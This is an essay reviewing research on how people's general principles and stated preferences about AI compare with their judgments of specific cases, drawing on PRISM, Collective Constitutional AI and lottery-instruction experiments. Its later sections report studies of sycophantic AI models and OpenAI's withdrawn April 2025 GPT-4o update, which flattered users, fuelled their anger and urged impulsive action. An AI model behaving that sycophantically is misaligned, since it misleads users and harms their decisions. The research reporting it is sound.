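People's idea of AI may have changed as well. The effects in Kim and Duhachek's studies depended on whether the agent could learn from its environment, an ability that conflicts with the usual idea of a machine. Human-like features also made AI more persuasive on questions of "why", according to UTS, Kim's university. Many people now talk to chatbots that hold long conversations and have human names, so the 2020 results may not apply to them. Both papers also rely on construal level theory, which has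 a poor record in replications, so their results need repeating before anyone designs a survey around them.

Kirshner's other studies, with 1,148 participants, varied the distance of the task. People were generally more likely to prefer an algorithm's advice when the task was more distant, because they had less confidence in human advisers for distant tasks but the same confidence in algorithms. This fits the earlier finding that people preferred a chatbot more often for distant trips than for near ones, though convenience could also explain that preference.

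A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluated it as bystanders. The preference was also weaker when the decision had little to do with them personally. This matters for training on human feedback because raters often judge replies to an invented user. Someone who rates an AI's health plan highly for a stranger might still want a human doctor's advice before following it themselves.

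## General principles and particular cases

People who agree on a principle often disagree about the cases it covers. In an American study from 1960, nearly all voters endorsed each of several democratic principles, but only 44% would have let a Communist give a speech in favour of communism. These questions differ in wording, which can vary independently of psychological distance. In research on AI, people's judgments also vary widely from case to case, and the principles they endorse often don't settle what an assistant should do.

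### Democracy and determinism

For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), the political scientists James Prothro and Charles Grigg interviewed 244 registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98% agreed with each general principle, for instance that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. Prothro and Grigg then asked about ten applications of these principles. In each case, fewer than 90% of the voters gave the democratic answer.

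| Application | Share giving the democratic answer |
|---|---|
| Letting a Black candidate who wins the election become mayor | 81% |
| Allowing a speech for government ownership of big industries | 79% |
| Allowing a speech against churches and religion | 63% |
| Letting poorly informed people vote in a city referendum | 49% |
| Allowing a Communist to speak in favour of communism | 44% |
| Letting people who pay no taxes vote on tax-funded projects | 21% |

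Prothro and Grigg noted that a Black candidate had recently campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee and nobody had tried to stop him, even though many white respondents there said that a Black person should not be allowed to run. In that instance, the general principle was a better guide to what people did than their answers about the case, so answers about cases do not necessarily show what people really think.

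Philosophers found an even larger gap with a question about free will. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Nichols and Knobe had students read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every human decision. They asked some students whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 14% said yes. Other students read about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% of them said Bill was fully morally responsible. The two majorities can't both be right, because if Bill is fully responsible, then a person in that universe can be.

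Assuming a bell curve, a change from 14% to 72% is a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. That is around 20 times the effect that the 78-lab replication project found when it changed the timing of everyday activities from tomorrow to next year. The comparison is rough because Bill's story adds a murder as well as making the question more specific.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Nahmias and Murray (2010) found that people were more willing to hold someone responsible in a specific case than in general. Sarkissian and colleagues (2010) put the general question to students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia, and most in each place said that nobody in such a universe could be fully responsible.

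### Why the answers differ

Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion distorts judgments of vivid cases. To test this, they compared two crimes in the same universe. When the crime was rape, 64% held the man fully responsible, compared with 23% when it was tax evasion. Later studies gave this idea less support. Feltz and Cova combined the available studies in 2014 and found that emotion made little difference to such judgments. Cova and colleagues had earlier tested patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion, who held wrongdoers responsible about as readily as healthy people did. When Feltz, Cokely and Nadelhoffer gave the same people both an upsetting and a mild case, most answered both the same way.

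People may also understand the two questions differently. Nahmias and Murray found that many participants took the description of the universe to mean that people's decisions have no influence on what they do. They misread it, since decisions can have causes and still have effects. This misreading was more common when the question was general, and people who made it were much less likely to believe in moral responsibility. If this is the main reason for the gap, the error is in the general answers, and the vivid case helps people understand the question.

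Ordinary principles can also be read in different ways. Someone who agrees that the minority should be free to criticize the majority may mean that this is a good rule with some exceptions. If so, they don't contradict themselves by naming an exception, just as someone who says that birds fly can accept that penguins don't.

Finally, a case can supply information that the general question leaves out. Voters who heard "the minority" in 1960 may have pictured the party that lost the last election. When they were asked about a Communist, they had to consider a minority that many of them believed would abolish elections if it won. Opposing the speech may still have been wrong, but those who opposed it were responding to something the principle hadn't brought to mind. Similarly, in Dreksler and colleagues' survey, support for an AI project in 2034 fell sharply once people learned that it had no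 safeguards.

These explanations predict different results. If missing information causes the gap, the gap should shrink when the general question mentions the difficult cases, for example by adding "including groups that oppose democracy". If emotion causes it, that addition should have little effect, and describing the case in unemotional language should shrink the gap more. If people read the principle as a rule of thumb, they should answer "usually" when asked whether they mean "always" or "usually".

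Distance can also matter even when the wording stays general. Roskies and Nichols (2008) described either our own universe or another one as deterministic. People were more willing to say that the inhabitants could be morally responsible when the universe was ours. This may be because rejecting responsibility in our own world would mean giving up blame and punishment, whereas rejecting it in an imaginary world would change nothing for us.

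### Wanting an explanation and wanting the right answer

An AI system is interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked people how important interpretability was for 20 uses of AI, from reviewing parole to organizing photos. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave almost the same average ratings, 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5. Interpretability mattered even for systems that only made recommendations. Participants rated it about 1.5 points more important when the stakes were high than when they were low, and about 0.6 points more important when the AI was allocating something scarce.

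In another experiment, Nussberger and colleagues varied the stakes and the scarcity within the same use of AI, such as distributing vaccines. Higher stakes and greater scarcity each again made interpretability more important to people. But when participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first, even when stakes were high and resources scarce.

That is less contradictory than it sounds, because a patient can care more about the explanation for a cancer diagnosis than about the explanation for a film recommendation, and care even more that the diagnosis is right. Importance ratings don't reveal this priority, because people can rate everything as important. The rating question also removed accuracy as a consideration by asking how much interpretability mattered "even if it performs accurately".

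The ratings were already about particular uses of AI, although these results are often summed up as a conflict between a general value and particular choices. Unlike the ratings, the choices required people to give something up. A question about a particular case doesn't necessarily involve a trade-off, and a general question can involve one, as in "Should AI be accurate or easy to understand, if it can't be both?"

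People's answers to that question would probably depend on what they imagined the AI was doing. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios, but in two scenarios outside healthcare they valued explainability at least as highly. Some wanted explanations to help people learn and improve their prospects. With only 36 jurors, the exact votes are weak evidence of what the British public thinks, but the jurors had discussed the scenarios for days, so snap judgments can't explain why their preferences differed between them.

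### A hundred uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of case judgments. In the study, 589 Americans rated how acceptable they found different ways to use or treat AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each person rated 12 of the 100 cases, so about 70 people rated each case. Average ratings ran from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy.

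The ratings varied widely even within healthcare.

| Use of AI in healthcare | Average acceptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring someone's health and scheduling appointments | 4.94 |
| Discovering drugs | 4.89 |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | 3.75 |
| Diagnosing mental health conditions | 3.10 |
| Giving medical advice without input from a professional | 2.98 |
| Performing surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 |
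| Managing childbirth, including delivering the baby | 1.75 |

Eriksson and colleagues did not ask whether AI in healthcare is acceptable in general, so the study can't show a gap between general and specific answers. It does suggest that the general question would be hard to interpret, because someone thinking of drug discovery and someone thinking of a robot midwife could give opposite answers even if they agreed about both uses.

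The list also illustrates that wording an item as a particular case doesn't make its subject psychologically near. Some items describe everyday office software, but one describes physically merging a pet with AI to make it more intelligent. As with driverless cars, people tended to be more accepting of the uses they had more experience with. Experience may have made them more accepting, or they may have tried the uses they already accepted.

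Participants also marked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. The shares who ticked these five boxes predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. This may be partly because people ticked boxes that fitted their overall opinion. To check, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and the five qualities still predicted 47% of the variation. So general considerations such as honesty seem to matter in particular cases, but we can't learn from a general question which considerations people will see in a case or how they will weigh them against each other.

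Two recent results resemble Prothro and Grigg's finding, but the questions behind them are too different to show that anyone abandoned a principle. Eriksson and colleagues cite the 2023 AIMS survey, in which 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI deserves respectful treatment. In their own study, participants rated how acceptable it was to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing. The average was 5.24, well on the acceptable side of the scale. Eriksson and colleagues call this combination of courtesy and control a paradox. But an AI that claims to be conscious may not be conscious, and people can think a being deserves respect without thinking a company must keep it running forever.

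### How the public wrote a constitution in 2023

In the best-known attempt to let the public write principles for an AI model, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans for general rules and received them. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reported the results that October. Under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", participants voted on short statements and could then add their own. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

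The organizers had written 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible", because people in trial runs without examples were often confused about what to propose. They removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275 statements. They then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion and calculated a consensus score for each statement:

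consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The threshold for inclusion was 0.723. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have narrowly missed it, with a score of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). This rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted. It also favours statements that few people could object to, and making a statement vague is an easy way to avoid objections.

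The organizers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains the resulting 75 principles. Some are fairly specific, such as one about asking the user for clarification when a question is unclear. Others are very general, favouring the response that "has the most good qualities", is "as smart as possible" or is "most acceptable".

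None of the constitution's 75 principles describes a particular situation. The constitution favours the response that is "as truthful as possible" and also the one that is "most friendly", but it gives no guidance for when these conflict, as they can when a user shares a bad café plan. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the project left such trade-offs to the model, and that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it. It suggests that future projects show participants examples of a model's behaviour, so that they can connect the abstract principles to what the model would do.

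This makes the project's high level of agreement harder to interpret. *Collective Constitutional AI* suggests that public participation could overcome partisan divides, since the votes showed little polarization. But Prothro and Grigg's voters also agreed almost unanimously until the questions became specific. Participants might have disagreed much more if they had voted on how the model should answer particular political questions.

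The principles were still useful despite their general wording. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's principles and the other used 58 written by Anthropic. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well on language and maths. However, nobody measured whether the public's model did what the participants had in mind when they voted.

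### Which phrasings fit people's choices

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied which principles best match the responses people prefer. They collected 185 principles, including some from the public project, and 1,800 conversations in which a person had chosen between two responses. They then had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, use each principle to choose between the same two responses. On average, the model agreed with the person 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

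Positive principles such as "Choose the response that is most reliable" matched people's choices more often than negative ones such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable". The odds of a match were 27% higher for positive principles, although Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as 27% more likely to match. If a negative principle matched 55% of choices, a positive one would match about 61%. Principles about traits, which describe what an assistant is like across situations, had 5% lower odds of a match than principles about behaviour, which describe what it does. This is a difference of roughly one percentage point.

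Making principles more concrete in this sense helped very little. One of the most general principles, which asks for "the better answer", best matched people's choices in conversations about helpfulness, at 68.5%. This success is rather empty, because the principle leaves it to the model to decide what makes an answer better.

The study also doesn't show which principles people would endorse, because a model applied them and no participant saw them. A more capable model might apply the same wording differently. When Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's 58 principles, the models improved most on specific prohibitions, such as not giving the impression of medical expertise. They did worse than an untrained baseline on several broad, positive principles about human rights and the good of humanity. A developer who chose principles only because they matched people's preferences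 might therefore choose some that are hard for a model to follow.

### Answers without opinions

Some people who endorse a principle may have no considered opinion about it at all. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about political surveys in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Suppose that some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers by tossing a coin. If s is the share with fixed opinions, then

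share on the same side = s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal 13/20, s has to be 0.3, so fewer than a third of the respondents would have had an opinion to report.

People's answers on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business differed no more over four years than over two. If people had held real opinions and changed them, the answers should have differed more over the longer period. Tossing a coin would produce the same pattern, and Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability among people with real opinions, because they would understand the question differently each time, and on his account the remedy is a better question.

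In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply Converse's argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that developers should find out whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. People may form a judgment on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and two people may both value "helpful" responses when one means informative and the other means comforting. They extend this doubt to the principles in AI constitutions, because a vote for a principle is also a human judgment that developers treat as stable.

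Their own evidence, however, concerns ratings of cases. One person in the PRISM dataset rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests to an AI are, one person scored two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Most ratings were steadier. When two PluriHarms requests meant the same thing, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The inconsistency can still affect results, because people who rated inconsistently also tended to see less harm. Leaving them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

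Asking about cases therefore doesn't guarantee a considered answer. The random answering Converse described also doesn't explain the strong support for general principles, since random answers would split people evenly. The 95% who endorsed democratic principles in 1960 would probably have done so again a month later. Their support may have been sincere and stable even though they had never worked out whether it meant letting a Communist give a speech. Researchers can detect random answers by repeating the question, but to learn whether people have worked out what a principle implies, they have to ask the same people about cases too.

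### Annotators' choices and stated principles

A developer might hope that annotators, the people who compare responses for training, apply the principles the public supports. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how well annotators' choices fit a list of principles. They borrowed the idea of discretion from law, where judges have room to decide when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. Annotators have similar room when they choose the better of two responses.

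Buyl and colleagues used as their principles the 21 statements that had started off the public constitution project. They took pairs of responses from two datasets, one that Anthropic had collected to make models less harmful and a similar one from Peking University. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response in each pair, if either, each principle favoured. In 15% to 20% of pairs, some principles favoured one response and some favoured the other.

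When the principles agreed on the better response, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in the Peking dataset. Random choice would have produced 50%, so the choices fitted the principles fairly well, especially in the Peking data. The Peking annotators also judged helpfulness and safety separately, and went against agreeing principles in 20% of helpfulness judgments and 14% of safety judgments.

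Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, which seems too strong. The annotators had not seen the 21 principles or agreed to follow them. The principles counted as agreeing even if only one favoured a response and none opposed it, so an annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o could also misjudge which response a principle favoured. When GPT-4o chose between the responses, it went against agreeing principles less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's dataset. Some of the annotators' apparent disagreement with the principles is therefore probably due to how GPT-4o interpreted them.

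When principles conflicted, annotators' choices showed priorities that the list didn't contain. In Anthropic's dataset, annotators sided most often with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and usually against helpfulness, obedience and free speech. They didn't side with any principle every time. This order partly reflects the dataset's purpose, because Anthropic collected the comparisons to reduce harm. Annotators comparing replies to café plans might well have put helpfulness near the top.

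## What people say matters and what they reward in AI responses

People who say that an attribute like helpfulness matters especially to them give slightly higher ratings to AI models that others find strong on it. But these general priorities predict very little about the concrete features people reward, above all the length of a response. Both findings come from an October 2026 analysis of nearly 30,000 rated responses, the closest evidence so far on how people's general wishes for AI relate to their judgments of particular replies. Research on flattery also finds that people ask for truthful AI but then often prefer an assistant that agrees with them. None of these studies varied psychological distance on its own, so they can't show whether it contributes to the gap between what people say they want and what they reward.

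### Two kinds of rating from the same people

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset that a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk collected in late 2023. PRISM participants first rated how important certain attributes were in an AI language model, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave helpfulness 90, factuality 89, good writing 87, safety 81, a range of viewpoints 76, creativity 70 and agreement with their own values 54.

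Many people rated nearly everything as important, so Chen and colleagues mostly used relative priorities. These measure how far someone rated an attribute above or below their own average, in units of that person's standard deviation. If your seven ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and you gave factuality 90, your relative priority for factuality is 1.

Participants then held a median of six conversations, some about whatever they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening request in each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these responses, from 21 models to 1,396 people born in 75 countries. Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same request from the same person, so generous raters and easy requests can't distort the results.

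### The weight of length

Chen and colleagues had a computer measure twelve features of each response. Seven were meant to match the attributes in the survey. The other five, including length, were things the survey had not asked about. Chen and colleagues then estimated how many rating points went with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature, holding constant the other features, the model that wrote the response and its position on the screen. These are some of the results:

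| Feature of the response | Attribute it was meant to match | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Phrases that urge caution | Safety | 0.05 |

Length mattered most. Later in each conversation, when participants compared two responses from the same model, longer responses still did better, but by only 1.84 points.

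Participants may have favored longer responses because they were more complete, rather than because wordiness fooled them. The responses were all very short. Kirk's team had told the models to stay under 50 words, the median response had 57, and about 13% broke off in the middle of a sentence. In written comments on their conversations, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, while 7% asked for shorter ones. Their ratings therefore agree with what many of them said they wanted when they could raise the subject themselves.

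After each conversation, participants also judged how well their favourite response had done on each attribute the survey covered, and they tended to find longer ones more factual. Someone who rewards length may think they are rewarding information.

### Three measures of the same attribute

The planned test was whether people's priorities predict what they reward. If you put factuality first, a more factual response should gain more points from you than from someone who puts it last. In a simplified form,

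points gained per standard deviation of the attribute = β + γ × relative priority

where β is the gain from a person with an average priority for the attribute, and γ is how much that gain rises with the priority. If priorities have nothing to do with ratings, γ is zero.

To calculate γ, researchers have to measure how factual or creative a response is. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

- The first uses the matching text feature. For factuality, this is the number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words, not counting capitals that merely start a sentence.
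- The second combines all twelve text features, giving more weight to those that best predicted how participants perceived the attribute.
- The third ignores the text and uses the model's reputation, meaning how strong other participants found that model on the attribute.

The table shows the average γ across the seven attributes.

| Measure of the attribute | Estimated separately | All three in one model |
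|---|---|---|
| Matching text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Text features weighted by perception | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The planned test, which used only the matching text features, gave 0.09 (p = 0.30), almost the same as the first row, so it showed no reliable link. The link with reputation was clear (p < 0.001). It was strongest for helpfulness and good writing, and indistinguishable from zero for creativity and agreement with one's own values.

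Even the clear link is small. If one model's reputation for an attribute is a standard deviation better than another's, a person whose relative priority for that attribute is 1 would favour the first model by about 1.9 points more than a person whose relative priority is −1 would. By comparison, the best and worst responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

The models' reputations on different attributes were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92, so a good reputation for factuality might just mean that the model is good at everything. But when Chen and colleagues mismatched the attributes, for instance by pairing people's priority for safety with the models' reputation for creativity, the average γ fell to −0.06. People's priorities must therefore reflect something about the particular attribute they name.

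### Why self-knowledge isn't the whole problem

People's priorities predicted their ratings when researchers measured a response's attributes by other people's impressions, but not when they measured them by counting words. This suggests that people have some idea of what they value in a response, and that the word counts measured something much more concrete than the priorities described. "Factual," for example, describes a reader's impression of a whole response, which may have little to do with how many capitalized words it contains.

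The counts are also poor measures. A response full of invented dates would score well on the feature for factuality, and in the PRISM data that feature was almost unrelated to how factual participants found a response. The failure of the planned test is therefore at least as much evidence about the text features as about the people. Reputations also average many people's impressions, which removes a lot of noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference, and the measure in the middle of the table did not differ reliably from either of the others.

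Comments about length are better evidence that people know something about their own tastes. Chen and colleagues scored each person's earlier conversations by the share with a request for shorter responses minus the share with a request for longer ones. The higher the score, the less that person rewarded length in the next conversation. As a rough guide,

points for length = 5.6 − 3.5 × score

Someone who had asked for shorter responses in half of their earlier conversations would rate a response about 3.8 points higher if it were one standard deviation longer. By this estimate, even someone who had asked for shorter responses in every conversation would still reward length a little. The seven relative priorities added no detectable information about how much someone rewarded length, which is unsurprising because none of them is about length.

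This result needs to be replicated. The computer rules used to identify requests missed roughly four in five of them, according to an independent coder's check. Oddly, whether a person made a request in a conversation did not predict how much they had rewarded length in that conversation.

People differ in how long they like responses to be, and these differences are fairly stable. If people's preferences follow a bell curve, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that about 9% of people generally prefer shorter responses. Each person's preference also varies between conversations. With that variation included, length would count against a response in about one conversation in six.

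But six conversations are too few to work out one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two responses someone would rate higher, a model of what people in general prefer was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy. Adding their comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11.

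Chen and colleagues mention construal level theory as one possible account of the mismatch, but their study did not experimentally test the effect of distance. All participants answered the general questions first and then rated particular responses, and both tasks concerned present-day models and the participants' own preferences. The tasks also differed in wording, and only the rating task gave participants a response to read. Those differences could produce the whole mismatch even if distance had no effect.

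### The same people two years later

People's later ratings might also fail to match their general wishes because they have changed their minds. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting PRISM participants back in September 2025. The 530 who returned had much more experience with AI by then, and the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

In 2023, the participants wrote a few sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Kirk and colleagues later showed them these instructions and asked whether they still represented their preferences, and 92% agreed that they did. Given the chance to edit the text, 47% did, mostly with small changes. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

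The 92% figure probably overstates how stable people's wishes are. It is easier to agree with your old answer than to rewrite it, and few people would take back a request for honesty. If the participants had written new instructions before seeing the old ones, they might have stressed different things. Still, hardly anyone rejected what they had written, even though two years of rapidly growing AI use had given them plenty of reasons to.

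Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on someone's own ratings pleases that person more than one trained on everybody's. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. One was the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Another was the same model trained further on the pooled PRISM ratings, and a third was also trained on the participant's own ratings. The fourth was the original model with a description of the participant in its instructions.

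| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the original (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pooled and personal ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on what people in general had liked. Personalization added about 1.5 points, which was only just distinguishable from chance. When participants said how much they would pay for each model, personalization added ten cents a week.

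The descriptions did poorly, but they weren't a clean test of stated preferences. About half the participants got a description with only demographic facts, such as age and employment, and the other half got one that mixed these facts with a summary of their conversations, ratings and written wishes. The description-based models also wrote the shortest responses, and much of their disadvantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

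Different measures of what people prefer also disagree with each other. People ranked their highest-rated model first about 69% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they typed to each. These signals matched people's explicit preferences in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among four models. A company that treats time spent with an assistant as evidence of approval would often pick a model other than the one its users rate highest.

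### Instructions and choices about money

Perhaps people would describe their preferences better if they had a good reason to. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They had 267 Americans choose from pairs of lotteries, such as a guaranteed payment or a chance of a larger one. After 13 choices, each participant wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and the agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a financial incentive to write clear instructions.

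Participants then made 13 new choices, which Ellis and Huang compared with the predictions of two agents, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The agent that had seen the participant's 13 earlier choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that had read the written instructions was right 71% of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the participant was right 65% of the time. Seeing just two past choices was about as useful as reading the instructions, as long as those choices were not too easy.

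The gap of three points is statistically reliable, but it comes to less than half a question out of 13. It is also partly built into the test, because success means matching what people later choose. If someone writes "don't let me gamble" and then gambles, an agent that follows the instructions loses a point, even though the person may have meant what they wrote. The test doesn't show whether an agent should follow the written instructions or the later choice.

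The problem seems to be that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, since words can carry the information. Ellis and Huang had Claude look at each participant's first 13 choices and write instructions on their behalf. An agent that followed these instructions was right 73% of the time, about as often as the one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the participants' own. They also used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people tended to write about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it.

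Participants could not tell whether their choices or their instructions served them better. When they had to decide which to hand over, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better option, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. If everyone had handed over their choices, about 62% would have been right.

Past behaviour seems to predict preferences better in these results than in Chen and colleagues', where six PRISM conversations did little to predict a person's next rating. But the tasks are very different. Two choices can reveal whether someone likes risk because a lottery consists of a few prizes and probabilities, whereas a chat response can be good or bad in many ways, and which of them people care about depends on what they have asked. Distance probably doesn't explain the gap in the lottery experiment, because the instructions and the choices concerned the same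 kind of lottery, the same person and the same session.

### Wanting truth and liking agreement

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of participants' written instructions in the PRISM survey asked for truthfulness, more than twice the share for any other value.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how people react to sycophantic AI when they ask it for personal advice. They first showed that sycophancy is common by giving 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who is to blame. When readers had blamed the poster, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported that the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

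Two experiments with 1,604 people in total compared sycophantic replies with more critical ones. In the first, people read about someone else's conflict and an AI's reply to it, and answered as if they were that person. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. In both experiments, people who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

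The extra 9% was the same for an imagined conflict and a real one. If flattery appealed to people mainly when their own feelings were at stake, the second experiment, with real conflicts, should have shown a bigger preference for it. The comparison is loose, because the first experiment used a single written reply and the second a whole conversation. Participants in the first were also asked to put themselves in the other person's place. Still, these results show no sign that people like flattery less when the problem isn't theirs.

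People also choose agreeable assistants when they can compare them with others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with 33% expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

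People who say they want honest AI may reward sycophantic answers because they believe those answers are honest. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people in an earlier experiment on personal conflicts rated sycophantic models as less biased than other models. If you think you were right to be angry and an assistant agrees, its answer will seem accurate, so you can rate it highly and sincerely ask for truthful AI without noticing any conflict.

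### How strong the taste for flattery is

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people want only so much flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one OpenAI model four personalities. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, two were instructed to be mildly or extremely sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test, simulated users kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the extremely sycophantic one 9%.

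Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the accurate version scored 3.7 for respect, 3.8 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust. The ordinary version scored 4.4 for satisfaction and 4.3 for trust. It was already agreeable, and the two sycophantic versions did no better than it did on any of these measures.

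A discussion of the four-day week has no single correct answer, so these people did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accurate version's manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both at once. An assistant that disagreed warmly might have scored as well as the others, which would matter a great deal to a developer who wants an assistant to criticize café plans frankly.

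*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar limit. Participants who didn't know which model or instructions they had been given said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task, and the researchers followed through on some of their choices. People did not want more sycophancy than the ordinary model provided. This fits the idea that companies have already adjusted their models to the level of agreement users like, but it doesn't show that users would welcome less agreement.

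The ratings that developers collect for training show only a modest preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human judgments and found that the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, and that this preference was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. In PRISM, stock phrases of praise or sympathy, such as "great question" or "I completely understand", made almost no difference to ratings (0.09 points per standard deviation). Crude flattery evidently doesn't impress people much, and what they do like may be harder to separate from good advice.

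Training can still turn a modest preference into a noticeable change in a model. In the PRISM-X experiment, additional training on people's ratings raised sycophancy by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, according to an AI grader, and raised specificity by a similar amount. Each point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, and each point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying the changes by these values suggests that greater specificity added about 2.2 points to the trained models' ratings and greater sycophancy about 1.1, so people mostly rewarded better content but also rewarded flattery.

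### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same thing happened on a far larger scale with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI estimated in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Besides making the model complimentary, the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

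During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several criteria, such as whether they are correct, follow the Model Spec and please users. The weights of these scores determine what the model learns. OpenAI believes that the new score based on users' clicks, together with the update's other changes, reduced the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

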